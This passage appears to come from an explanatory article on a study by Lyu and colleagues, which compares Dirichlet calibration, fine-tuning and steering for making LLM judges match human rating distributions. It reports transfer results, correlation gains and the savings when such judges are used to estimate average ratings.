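| Dirichlet calibration | 0.732 | 0.489 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.786 | 0.450 |
| Steering | 0.850 | 0.473 |

Of the three trained methods, Dirichlet calibration is the worst on the benchmark it was trained on but the best on a new one, probably because it learns fewer details of any particular dataset. Steering transferred almost perfectly from fluency to consistency, but most ratings for both qualities are 5s, so a judge could do well on both just by learning that. When Lyu and colleagues trained steering on chatbot answers, it made the judge worse on several SummEval qualities.

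A developer who wants to score a new quality will therefore usually need some human ratings of it. For output correction, a few may be enough. With 100 training summaries, Dirichlet calibration had an RPS of 0.611 on coherence, within 0.011 of its result with the full training set. Steering had an RPS of 0.576 and fine-tuning 0.602. But these runs also used all 320 validation summaries to choose settings, so they needed ratings for 420 summaries in total. With about 1,000 training items on a sentiment dataset, fine-tuning clearly outperformed the other two methods.

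### Ordinary correlations and population averages

A judge trained on distributions can also become better at predicting the average rating. Lyu and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between the mean of each judge's distribution and the mean human rating. Across 11 benchmarks, steering raised the average correlation from 0.449 to 0.579, and fine-tuning raised it to 0.630. On SummEval, steering helped most with coherence (from 0.407 to 0.666) and least with relevance (from 0.518 to 0.562).

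The next best method that leaves the model's weights unchanged, a version of *SAJA* (Kola, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), averaged 0.474. SAJA has the judge fill in a rubric with several scores, then learns to combine them into one. Lyu and colleagues caution that the methods had different numbers of human labels. SAJA used at most 1,500 labelled items and another method only 30, while steering had the full training set, which had more than 14,000 items on one benchmark. SAJA's limit didn't matter on SummEval, which had only 960 training summaries. The better version of SAJA still reached only 0.516 on coherence, so steering's advantage there doesn't come from having more labels.

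Researchers often need only the average rating of a large collection. They can estimate it by having a judge rate every item and people rate a small sample. In the simplest version, they subtract the judge's ratings from the human ratings on the sample, average the differences, and add the result to the judge's overall average. If the judge's overall average is 3.9 and people rate the sampled items 0.4 lower than the judge on average, the estimate is 3.5. The estimate is more precise when the judge follows human ratings closely on individual items, because the differences then vary less.

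Lyu and colleagues tested this on two collections of chatbot answers, with human ratings for 10% of the items. Using the steered judge improved the estimate as much as having 38% to 39% more human-rated items, while the untrained judge helped little or made the estimate less precise. In HelpSteer2, the larger collection, 10% of the test set is about 473 answers, so the gain is equivalent to rating about 180 more. But steering the judge had required human ratings for 14,190 answers. Steering therefore saves human effort only if those ratings already exist or if researchers use the same judge for many later estimates.
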